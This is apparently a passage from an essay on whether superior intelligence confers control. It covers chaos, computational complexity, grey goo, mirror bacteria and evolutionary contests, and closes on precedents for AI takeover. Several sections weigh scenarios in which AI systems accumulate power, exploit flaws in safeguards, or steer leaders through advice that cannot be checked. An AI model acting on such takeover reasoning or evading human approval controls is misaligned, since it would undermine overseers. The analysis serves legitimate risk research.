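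Some things remain unpredictable no matter how many experiments anyone runs. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a slight error about the present eventually ruins the forecast. Weather is the standard example. More than about ten days ahead, detailed simulations predict the weather at a given place no better than its historical averages do.

Better measurement extends the forecast of a chaotic system only a little. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely gains ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely gains 20. Measurement can't improve forever either, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the state of a particle, and chaos can magnify that uncertainty until it affects large objects. Chaos therefore limits how much intelligence can improve forecasts. Beyond a certain date,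 even the best possible forecaster has to rely on averages, as a mediocre one does, although it may know them better.

But controlling a system doesn't always require a long forecast. A good pinball player can keep the ball within reach of the flippers without being able to predict where it will be after a dozen bounces. People build houses that stay warm in any weather, even though they can't predict the weather a month ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Touchette and Lloyd's work implies that a controller doesn't have to predict far ahead, but it does have to gather information at least as fast as the system produces new uncertainty.

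Instability can even help a controller. When small differences grow quickly, a small push at the right time has a large effect, so a system with little power could steer something very big. But the system has to keep measuring and correcting, because it can't foresee the distant results of a single push. A rival that reacts faster could cancel each push before its effect grew.

Access to the environment can matter more than intelligence. Suppose errors double every hour. A simple controller that corrects them hourly never lets them grow more than twofold, while a more intelligent one that can intervene only once a day faces errors that have grown by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The more intelligent controller could use its intelligence to find a way to intervene more often, but it would then have gained resources too.

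Chaos may also protect people from manipulation. Single neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how unpredictable this makes a person's decisions. If they are unpredictable enough, no AI could script a conversation months in advance, but a persuader who watches how people react doesn't need a script. A simpler way for people to be unpredictable is to decide by flipping coins, as the hider does in matching pennies.

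### Hard computations

Computation imposes a different kind of limit. A computer that solves a problem by checking every combination of n yes-or-no choices has to check 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. With a thousand times more computing power, it could handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

The technologist Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that smarter minds may be much harder to design. If the difficulty rises with the square of the mind's intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern finds this absurd, because the AI could copy itself with almost no effort and get a mind 100% as intelligent. Naam's argument makes more sense as a claim about diminishing returns, that each further gain in intelligence takes more computation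 than the last. Gwern answers that an AI could then buy more computers, and that brains already show diminishing returns. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and may not be 113 times as clever, but the difference was enough for them to remake the planet.

Gwern disputes nearly every step of the wider argument that most important problems are hard in the sense of complexity theory, so a better agent can solve only slightly larger ones. According to that argument, solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which have only small effects in the long run.

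The first step confuses worst-case difficulty with practical difficulty. The theorems and conjectures usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and few practical tasks need those. In the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, people have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that can't see as well as a person can follow lines painted on the floor.

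Even where the growth in computation can't be avoided, constant factors can give one agent a large advantage over another. Careful programming and specialized chips can make the same method run orders of magnitude faster. Complexity theory ignores such differences by design, so it can't show that humans and AI systems would perform similarly. Gwern adds that AI has other advantages unrelated to hard computations. Producing a human Go champion takes a pool of millions of children and at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with a Go program can copy it to another computer.

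Gwern's most important reply for contests is that a small edge can bring a large reward. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second still takes the prize. Gwern estimates that the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Without draws, it would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. An investor who earns an extra 1% a year gains little at first, but the difference compounds.

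These replies refute the claim that complexity makes AI harmless, but they don't show that the more intelligent side's advantage grows without limit. Suppose each additional choice doubles the computation both sides need, and the more intelligent side, A, has a thousand times the computing power of its rival, B. A can then handle about ten more choices than B, whether B can handle 30 or 300. That lead may be enough to win every contest that depends on those ten choices, but it grows only if A keeps increasing its share of computing power or finds a method whose computing needs grow more slowly.

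### A better method that nobody can use

In October 2026, AI systems found such a method for 3-SAT, a problem that many researchers thought had none. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have its stated value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. Under the hypothesis, better methods might lower c, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

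OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis, and so did an internal Claude model, whose proof Anthropic published in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Its method always gives the correct answer, and it counts how many assignments work. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in OpenAI's method is at most some constant times

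n × log log n / √(log n)

As n increases, this becomes a smaller fraction of n, so the method eventually takes fewer steps than any that takes 2ᶜⁿ, however small c is. An agent that knows the method has an asymptotic advantage over one that doesn't.

But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would still be 97% of n for a problem with a million variables. It would fall to a tenth of n only when n reached roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, while the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

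The true constants make these algorithms even less practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, the threshold was 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions, which Majdoddin's improvements lowered to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate fell from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). Better constants can't make the method practical, because no method built on the same grid-like plan can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's method is no more practical. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) found that it tries every assignment when a problem has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions.

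Programs that solve real 3-SAT problems use a different approach, conflict-driven clause learning. When such a program reaches a dead end, it works out which choices caused the conflict and adds a rule against repeating them. This approach has no comparable worst-case guarantee, but it can solve some practical problems with more than a million variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat it.

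Suppose Charlotte knows the new method and David has only an ordinary solver. David wins on every problem that fits in a computer, and Charlotte wins only on larger ones. Hutter's universal program has the same weakness as the new method. But the new method came from a discovery that AI systems made and human experts had missed, so it also shows that real intelligence can produce an asymptotic advantage with no practical value.

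The refutation still weakens the case for a permanent cap, since the supposed limit turned out to be a gap in human knowledge. Other supposed limits may turn out to be gaps too. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, including a way to multiply n-by-n tables of numbers in about n²·²⁵ steps. But the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead to a better method even where one exists.

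The new 3-SAT method also doesn't carry over to every hard problem. Fortnow notes that it doesn't improve on existing methods for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point to a weaker, still plausible hypothesis, which rules out any method that solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power of n⁰·⁹⁹ steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. If it is true, 3-SAT remains almost as hard as people thought, and a large lead in computing power still lets a system solve only slightly larger problems.

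A much greater change would follow if P equaled NP, because a computer could then find the answer to a problem about as easily as check one, apart from a polynomial slowdown. The question is still open, and Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody should expect AI to settle it soon. He also thinks it matters less than it used to. Apart from breaking codes, he can think of few practical tasks that would need P to equal NP and that people can't already do by other means. This supports Gwern's view that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to what intelligent systems can achieve. It also suggests that some benefits of greater intelligence are already available to anyone with good software, including a less intelligent competitor.

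### Does the advantage shrink over long plans?

Taking control of a country or a planet would presumably need a plan that lasts for years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps least with such plans, because the longer a plan takes, the more its outcome depends on events nobody can foresee. They accept that AI may far surpass people at tasks with quick results, such as writing code or designing a molecule. They also note that successful leaders of companies and countries aren't usually the most intellectually gifted people.

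Barak and Edelman's second point is that people can use AI for the short tasks. An AI with long-term goals would then be competing against human leaders who use other AI systems as engineers, analysts and programmers. If the AI's advantage is mostly in short tasks, these systems would give the human side much of the same advantage. The AI would have to win through better strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect its edge to be small.

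The best reply is that a long contest is usually a series of short ones. Like the pinball player, a strategist doesn't have to choose every move at the start. Suppose A makes a slightly better decision than B 51% of the time, B does so the other 49%, and each better decision earns one point. A has about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 decisions and about a 98% chance after 10,000, because A's expected lead grows faster than the random variation. Gwern makes the same point about people, whose intelligence matters little in most daily decisions but correlates strongly with how their lives turn out.

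In this example A's advantage grows with time, which is the opposite of what Barak and Edelman predict. The result depends on whether gains last. If they do, the benefits of good decisions accumulate. If unforeseeable events wipe out most of a gain within a year, A has only the benefit of its recent decisions, and waiting longer doesn't help. Markets, wars and politics contain both kinds of gain. A patent or a factory can earn money for decades, while an alliance may not survive an election. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger for elaborate schemes that someone has to get right in advance than for steady accumulation.

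The argument that human leaders can use AI tools has a weakness, because leaders benefit from AI advisers only if the advisers are honest and the leaders can tell good advice from bad. If leaders can't check the advice and follow it anyway, the AI systems are in effect making the long-term decisions, even if each system handles only one short task. But an AI exploiting this would have to coordinate many separate systems without anyone noticing, which would itself be a difficult long-term plan.

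### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on power instead of intelligence. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment, which is close to what control means here. As in Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob, people today owe their greater power to technology, not better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI should be compared with people who use technology, including AI. They also argue that society can keep highly capable systems from becoming powerful by limiting what they are allowed to do.

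Luuk recommends that companies give AI systems as few permissions as possible and require several people, or a physical key, to approve dangerous actions. An AI that persuaded one employee would still lack the authority to take those actions. These measures don't require making the AI less intelligent, and they would also work against a mediocre system.

The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but it doesn't show that intelligent systems will remain without power. A capable system can gain power because its owners profit from giving it access to accounts, machines and staff. Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode approval procedures that slow things down, and an owner who withholds access may lose business to a competitor who grants it. A capable system might also take power by exploiting a flaw in the safeguards. Luuk answers that the system would have to find the flaw,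 get enough access to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that a well-designed institution can make each of these difficult. This answer is reasonable for a nuclear plant with physical keys, but less reassuring for purely digital systems, where Luuk concedes that an AI could act before anyone had time to stop it.

Restrictions also have to last. If they had a 1% chance of failing each year, they would have about a 90% chance of lasting a decade but only a 37% chance of lasting a century. They would limit the advantage of intelligence in the long run only if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough, for example because people used the time to improve the safeguards.

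## Could a mindless self-replicator consume the planet?

Grey goo wouldn't think, so it would avoid the obstacles that slow experiments, chaos and hard computations pose for a system that wins by thinking. If it turned whatever it touched into copies of itself fast enough, it could beat far more intelligent rivals. Its main obstacles would be distance, energy and waste heat.

### From von Neumann to Drexler

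In the late 1940s von Neumann worked out in general terms what a machine needs in order to copy itself. His design combined a constructor, which can build any machine from a description, with a device that copies descriptions. The constructor reads a description of the whole machine and builds a second one. The copier then gives the second machine a copy of the description, so that it can build a third. The machine needs a supply of parts, but it doesn't have to understand its surroundings.

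The engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined self-replicating machines at the scale of molecules in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His example begins with one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. It makes a copy in 1,000 seconds and each copy does the same, so after ten hours there are more than 68 billion. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals did not run out long before then.

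Later in the book, Drexler warned that tougher machines might find their supplies in the natural environment. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his warning that omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler used the name "gray goo" to stress that a machine could wipe out all life and still be less interesting than a common weed, since evolutionary success doesn't necessarily make something valuable.

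Goo became the standard example of winning without intelligence because copying alone would explain its victory. It does the same thing everywhere, so it would fail almost every task in a broad test of intelligence. Like Touchette and Lloyd's reset button, it wouldn't need to observe what it changed.

Drexler later wished he had never used the term "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) and distracted from more serious issues, such as strategic competition.

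### Eighty-two minutes

Krueger's version of the scenario is simpler than Drexler's. He imagined goo that could use any matter on Earth and double once a minute, and he thought it would almost certainly consume the planet in less than a day. The arithmetic seems to support him. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, and

log₂(6 × 10²⁴) ≈ 82

so 1 kg of goo needs about 82 doublings, or 82 minutes. The starting amount hardly matters. A single gram would need only ten minutes more. The growth would also be easy to underestimate, because ten minutes before the end the goo would still make up only a thousandth of the planet.

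Krueger said he was ignoring transportation problems and the goo's initial distribution, but these are enough to overturn the result. A copy in the middle of the colony is surrounded by other copies, so growth shifts to the edge, which can advance only at a limited speed.

Suppose 1 kg of goo spreads over land, doubling its mass every minute by converting the living matter it finds, which Freitas puts at about 10 kg per square meter. After 20 minutes, the goo has grown to about 1,000 tonnes and consumed the living matter within 180 meters. To keep doubling every minute, its edge must then move outward at about 1 meter a second. By the fortieth minute, the edge would have to move at about 1 kilometer a second, three times the speed of sound.

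If the edge can't move faster than 1 meter a second, exponential growth ends after those first 20 minutes. The area then grows with the square of time, as it does for the crowded molecules in Kamimura and Kaneko's simulations. After a day the goo has covered about 23,000 square kilometers, or one part in 22,000 of the Earth's surface. It needs about 230 days to reach the far side of the planet, 20,000 kilometers away. At 10 meters a second, which Freitas takes as roughly the average wind speed, it would need about 23 days, compared with 30 by his own cruder formula.

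Freitas calculates that the minimum time falls with the square root of the number of release sites, so a million evenly spaced sites would cut it to 40 minutes. Distance therefore sets no absolute limit on how fast the goo could spread. But placing a million seeds evenly around the world takes planning and transport, so the goo's success would depend largely on whoever organized the release.

Another reason the whole planet couldn't be converted is that rock contains very little usable energy. By Freitas's figures, natural radioactivity in the crust supplies several hundred billion times less power per cubic meter than even the least demanding designs for such machines would need. Rebuilding the Earth would take all the sunlight that reaches it for about 100 million years, assuming 100 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, Freitas's figure for carbon-rich machines. Krueger's goo would have to do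 half of that rebuilding in its final minute, while giving off heat about 13,000 times as fast as the Sun.

Bacteria show how misleading this kind of arithmetic can be. The fastest ones reproduce in 15 to 20 minutes. If a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram doubled every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in 44 hours. But bacteria run out of food, other organisms eat them, and each kind can digest only certain things. Microbes have still transformed the planet over longer periods, as the rise of oxygen-producing ones shows.

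### Energy and waste heat

Living matter is a more realistic target than rock, because it contains both carbon and energy. Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first quantitative study of how fast machines could convert it into copies of themselves. He called the process ecophagy, meaning "eating the environment".

He estimated that the simplest machine able to do this would take at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. At that speed, and with no other limits, a single machine and its copies could convert all life on Earth in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

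Heat makes this impossible for any machine that uses energy in the way Freitas expects. The steps are as follows:

1. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. At 100 MJ per kilogram, rebuilding them releases 5 × 10²³ joules of heat.
2. The Earth has to radiate that heat into space on top of the heat it receives from the Sun, about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.
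3. A surface 4°C warmer can get rid of about 10¹⁶ extra watts, or 6% of the Sun's contribution. Dividing the total heat by this rate gives about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which Freitas rounds to 20 months.

With a copying time of 100 seconds, the goo would reach this heat limit within three hours. At that point, it would weigh about ten million tonnes, or two-millionths of all living matter. The remaining 19 or so doublings would take up nearly all of the 20 months, because each would take about twice as long as the one before.

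The heat limit slows the goo, but it protects people less than the delay suggests. Faster goo could finish in about two weeks if it heated the surface to the boiling point of water, and nearly everything would be dead well before then. Even the slow version would convert a tenth of all living matter in about two months, since it works at a constant rate once it reaches the heat limit. Losing crops might be enough to collapse civilization, so the goo could reach a decisive threshold, in the sense used for the earlier races, long before it had consumed everything.

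The result also depends heavily on the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Drexler has argued that machines could in theory need as little as 0.1 MJ per kilogram. They would produce a thousandth of the heat, and by Freitas's calculation the final doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling away the water they work in. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Plants, after billions of years of natural selection, still take in about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so he reasonably doubted that early machines would do much better, though physics doesn't rule it out.

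Finding enough energy might be as hard as getting rid of the heat. Wood contains about 19 MJ per kilogram, so if building a kilogram of machine took 100 MJ, the machines would have to burn about five kilograms of wood to do it. A clear day's sunlight would add at most about a tenth of the energy already stored in the living matter on the same ground. Freitas concludes that chemical energy alone may not be enough to convert everything. Scarce elements could also slow copying. The designs he considered use much more sulfur than living things contain, and collecting it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

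### Would anyone notice in time?

Freitas's main conclusion is that people would detect fast goo by its heat and would have time to respond to slow goo. He treated 4°C of global warming as close to the threshold for immediate detection by climatologists. That seems too high, since they can measure changes of about a tenth of a degree, although they might at first attribute a rise that small to something else.

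By the same calculation, goo that warmed the planet by no more than a tenth of a degree would need about 60 years to convert all living matter. It would remove about 1.6% each year, and plants might grow back that fast. Freitas estimates that the minimum rate needed to outpace natural regrowth is somewhere between 0.4% and 10% a year.

He also examined other forms of goo. One would grow on bare rock using sunlight and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. Another would grow on the seabed, where people could detect it by its heat before it had used a billionth of the available carbon.

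A third form, which he calls gray dust, would float in the air, feed on gases and sunlight, and eventually block out the Sun. In his fastest case, the dust blocks 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. If people first noticed the dust when it had dimmed sunlight by 1%, they would have about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas proposes catching the dust with a fleet of tiny machines carrying nets, but the fleet would take about a day to sweep the atmosphere once.

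He answers that dense dust shades itself. Once it covers the sky, it stops growing exponentially and grows at a constant rate, so the defenders can catch up. Better dust monitors might also detect it much earlier. Both points are sound, but the defense works only if somebody has already built the fleet and spread it around the world.

Freitas gives a simple condition for holding a population of replicators steady:

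defenders' mass ≥ (time to disable one replicator / time a replicator takes to copy itself) × replicators' mass

If a defender needs 10 seconds to find and disable a replicator that copies itself in 100 seconds, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass. He argues that defenders have other advantages if both sides have equally good technology. They can prepare in advance, they don't have to spend effort copying themselves, and wrecking a complex machine is usually easier than building one. Preparation is the least certain of these advantages, since governments may not pay for a worldwide defense against something nobody has seen.

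Readers raised doubts almost at once. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had been mostly about generalities, but had several concerns about the paper and didn't think it settled the matter. A reply on the same mailing list, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that the battles Freitas imagined weren't devious enough to represent a real arms race. It added that the first military uses of the technology would be better versions of familiar weapons, including nuclear ones, so even if the paper were right in every detail, it wouldn't prove that a safe path to nanotechnology exists.

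Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves on their own. He also called for infrared satellites to watch for hot spots, and for a long research program on defenses. He didn't want to stop nanotechnology as a whole. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book he wrote with Ralph Merkle, argues that a general ban would fail and would mostly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defenses.

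### Why accidental goo is unlikely

Drexler first pictured nanotechnology as relying on small machines that copied themselves, which made an escape seem like a natural risk of the industry. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that manufacturers don't need such machines. A desktop factory could hold specialized machines in fixed positions and pass parts between them on conveyors. It could make the parts for another factory, so output could still grow exponentially, but it couldn't move around, run on natural materials or mutate.

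Goo would need abilities that a factory has no use for. It would have to find materials in the wild, break them down, extract energy from them and survive the weather. The machinery for all this, and for copying itself, would have to fit into something microscopic. A factory doesn't acquire these abilities by malfunctioning. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that a dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build, and that people would have little reason to build one. They thought that nobody should be allowed to, and that new weapons were a more serious concern.

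Freitas agreed about accidents. He expected that goo able to eat the biosphere could appear only after a long, deliberate effort, possibly using artificial evolution. Neither work rules out sabotage or war, and Drexler accepted that runaway replicators are physically possible.

A replicator with a narrow diet would be easier to make than an omnivore. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple machines that live on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the tar in asphalt roads. His view is consistent with the argument about the Game of Life that uniform surroundings take less intelligence to control than varied ones. But a replicator that could consume only road asphalt would do enormous damage without taking over the planet. Freitas estimated the mass of the world's road asphalt at about 0.6% of the mass of all living things.

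### Is goo a rival to intelligence or a tool of it?

To consume the whole biosphere, a mindless self-replicator would have to digest wood, shells, leaves and flesh, work in deserts and oceans, and avoid becoming food for bacteria, which have had billions of years to evolve ways of breaking things down. Because it couldn't think, somebody would have to solve all of these problems in advance. Skeptics of grey goo therefore argue that the danger comes from intelligence. On this view, goo is a weapon that a very intelligent designer might use, and its victory would be a victory for intelligence.

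The argument is a good reason to doubt that grey goo will come before advanced AI. If designing grey goo takes a mind much better than any human's, a superintelligence would have to exist first, and grey goo would be only one of the many dangers it posed.

But being able to build something doesn't imply being able to control it. The designer could make a mistake, lose the only means of switching the goo off, or release it knowing that nobody would survive. Humans can already build weapons that might destroy civilization, and using such a weapon takes much less intelligence than inventing it. If the goo consumed its designer too, the designer would not have won control of the environment.

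The skeptics have a stronger argument about the opposition goo would face. A society that can build an omnivorous replicator probably has sensors, machines and AI systems of similar quality, and many more of them than the few copies the goo starts with. Goo would then lack the large head start that a less intelligent competitor usually needs. Its main advantage would be surprise, which Freitas's calculations suggest might last anywhere from hours to years, depending on how the goo spreads and who is monitoring for it. The danger is greatest if people learn to build replicators well before they can stop them.

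Krueger was partly concerned about a different kind of accident, in which AI systems acting freely in the world might create replicators by mistake or through indifference, and people might not notice fast enough. The most obvious replicators of this kind are programs that copy themselves between computers. Shah answered that many things could outcompete humanity in principle, and that this wouldn't change what he did unless someone could name a specific one that might plausibly exist.

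### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating one such self-replicator, mirror bacteria, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in all known life. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which have the same parts but don't match, like left and right gloves. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and left-handed ones for its proteins, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

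Nobody has made a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away, and two of them, writing later in *Think Global Health*, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the same range.

Adamala and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to evade many immune defenses and many of the viruses that infect bacteria, because both recognize many targets by molecular shape. They also expect mirror bacteria to evade many predators and most of the antibiotics that competing microbes produce. They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

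Such an organism could spread without reproducing unusually fast, because a population's growth rate is its reproduction rate minus its death rate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an ordinary soil bacterium reproduces at a rate of 1 a day and dies at the same rate, so its population stays level. A mirror bacterium might find less food it could use and reproduce at only 0.5 a day. But if predators and viruses rarely killed it and its death rate was 0.1 a day, its population would double about every 1.7 days until something else limited it.

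Food, competition and the environment would still limit a mirror bacterium, and the numbers for a real one are unknown. Adamala and colleagues describe their analysis as necessarily uncertain. It draws on what biologists know about immunity and ecology, and on experiments with individual mirror proteins, which don't reliably trigger the production of antibodies. Testing the whole prediction directly would require creating a mirror bacterium, which they want nobody to do. Most of the group started out skeptical, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, which is some evidence in the warning's favor.

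Mirror bacteria differ from grey goo in several ways. They would do most of their harm through infection, so they wouldn't need to digest everything, and they wouldn't turn the biosphere into copies of themselves. They also wouldn't produce the intense heat that Freitas hoped to use to detect fast goo. And they would evolve as they spread, so a defense that worked at first might stop working later.

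The skeptics' argument about design applies only partly to mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would be about as robust as the ordinary bacterium it was modeled on, because evolution would already have solved most of the problems of surviving outdoors. Other microbes would also be less of a threat to it than to a newly invented machine, because many of them couldn't digest it. Making one would still be harder than anything biological engineers have achieved. Evolution could hardly produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all of the molecules together. Intelligent designers would therefore have to make the first mirror bacteria, which could then spread without intelligence.

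Freitas's optimism about defenses doesn't apply to mirror life. His defenders succeed because they can reach every place where goo might grow. Adamala and colleagues conclude that countermeasures such as new antibiotics and resistant crops would be very unlikely to stop the spread of mirror life, since nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. They might protect some people and places. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports on a possible way to detect mirror life, which might give earlier warning but wouldn't remove it from soil or oceans.

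For this reason the group prioritized prevention. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. Safeguards could fail through evolution or human error, and other people could repeat the work without them. The group also asked funders not to support research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and proposed controls on a few of the steps toward making them. They wanted no new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, some of which might lead to useful medicines.

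In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) acted on part of this advice by issuing a policy that prohibits federal funding for several kinds of high-risk biological research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the dispute over the policy, reports that the ban covers mirror life. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

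A funding ban doesn't stop a private company or a laboratory in another country. Huxiu reports that the US government also wants to regulate privately funded research, which would need an act of Congress. It also reports that no government had formally outlawed research on mirror life as of September. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the title's claim, but finds that prevention is proving difficult. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists who are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, but researchers still disagree about whether to impose a ban now.

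## What happened when smarter and less smart competitors met?

Grey goo and mirror bacteria are hypothetical, but smarter and less smart competitors have met many times in nature, war and games. None of these contests fully tests the long-run claim, but we can count resources most exactly in chess, and biology covers the longest periods.

### Microbes and the atmosphere

Organisms without brains have changed the air far more than people have. Cyanobacteria are microbes that live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, and they give off oxygen as waste. Around 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. It was poisonous to many microbes alive at the time, and it later made large animals possible.

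Microbes also still greatly outweigh people. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and humans about 0.06 billion, a ratio of nearly 1,200 to 1. Most of those bacteria live deep underground, where they are hard to count. Later in 2018, the Deep Carbon Observatory, an international research program, estimated that all deep microbes contain only 15 to 23 billion tonnes of carbon, which is still at least 250 times the human figure.

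People have much more influence than their total weight suggests. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals by more than 20 to 1, and that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since before civilization began. Much of this was deliberate, since farmers choose which plants and animals live on their land. Cyanobacteria also had an enormous impact, but they had almost no control over it because they had no mechanism for setting a target oxygen level and adjusting the air to reach it.

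The distinction between intended changes and by-products favors intelligence less than it seems to. People have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since the eighteenth century, also as a by-product, by burning fossil fuels. And oxygen kills a vulnerable microbe whether or not anyone intended the change. Cyanobacteria therefore support Krueger's worry that a mindless process could make the environment unlivable for its competitors. But cyanobacteria took hundreds of millions of years to change the air, and no intelligent opponent was trying to stop them.

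### Brains in birds, mammals and Neanderthals

Birds offer a better test of whether intelligence helps, because people have released so many species in places where they had never lived. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005), in *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, compared the outcomes of more than 600 such introductions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to invent more new ways of feeding, which suggests that flexible behavior explains at least part of their success.

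Establishing a population falls far short of controlling an environment, and brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence. But the study measured brain size separately from whether a population established itself, so its result isn't circular. It supports the idea that intelligence is most valuable in unfamiliar surroundings, where inherited habits may not work.

Large brains also have disadvantages. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues (2016) studied 474 mammal species. Mammals with larger brains for their size have longer pregnancies, nurse their young longer and have smaller litters, and these traits increase their risk of extinction. The researchers found no direct benefit of larger brains that offset this risk.

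Slow reproduction makes a species more vulnerable to new dangers. Suppose females of one species raise one young every four years, while those of another raise four a year. If half of all adults are female, the first species can replace at most 12.5% of its adults each year, and the second 200%. A new danger that kills a fifth of adults every year will eventually wipe out the first species unless its members learn to avoid it, but will hardly affect the second.

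The two studies are compatible because they concern different dangers. An introduced bird has to find food and shelter in a strange place, which a clever bird can do. Most threatened mammals face hunting or the loss of their habitat to people, and being slightly cleverer than other mammals doesn't help much against either. Slow development may be less of a disadvantage for AI, because a new copy of a program doesn't need years of childhood.

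Modern humans replaced the Neanderthals roughly 40,000 years ago, and many explanations assume that modern humans were cleverer or better organized. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration and random species drift* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) examines whether the replacement needs such an explanation. In its model, small bands of both species occupy a region, and bands die out at random and others take their places. Neither species has any advantage, and the only difference between them is that modern humans keep arriving from Africa.

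Chance then favors modern humans, because more of them arrive if they die out in Europe, while a Neanderthal extinction is permanent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Europe has room for 500 bands, and the descendants of any one newly arrived band have a 1 in 500 chance of eventually filling every place. After 1,500 separate arrivals, the chance that at least one band's descendants will have done so is about 95%.

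Kolodny and Feldman found that, under a wide range of assumptions, a steady supply of modern humans moving in would have been enough to replace the Neanderthals, even with no advantage in intelligence. The Neanderthals' disappearance is therefore weak evidence that intelligence wins. The model doesn't show that the two species were equally intelligent, and Kolodny and Feldman present it as a baseline for testing other explanations.

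### Small forces that conquered empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) describes three cases in which a small European force quickly defeated much larger powers. He uses them to argue that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over.

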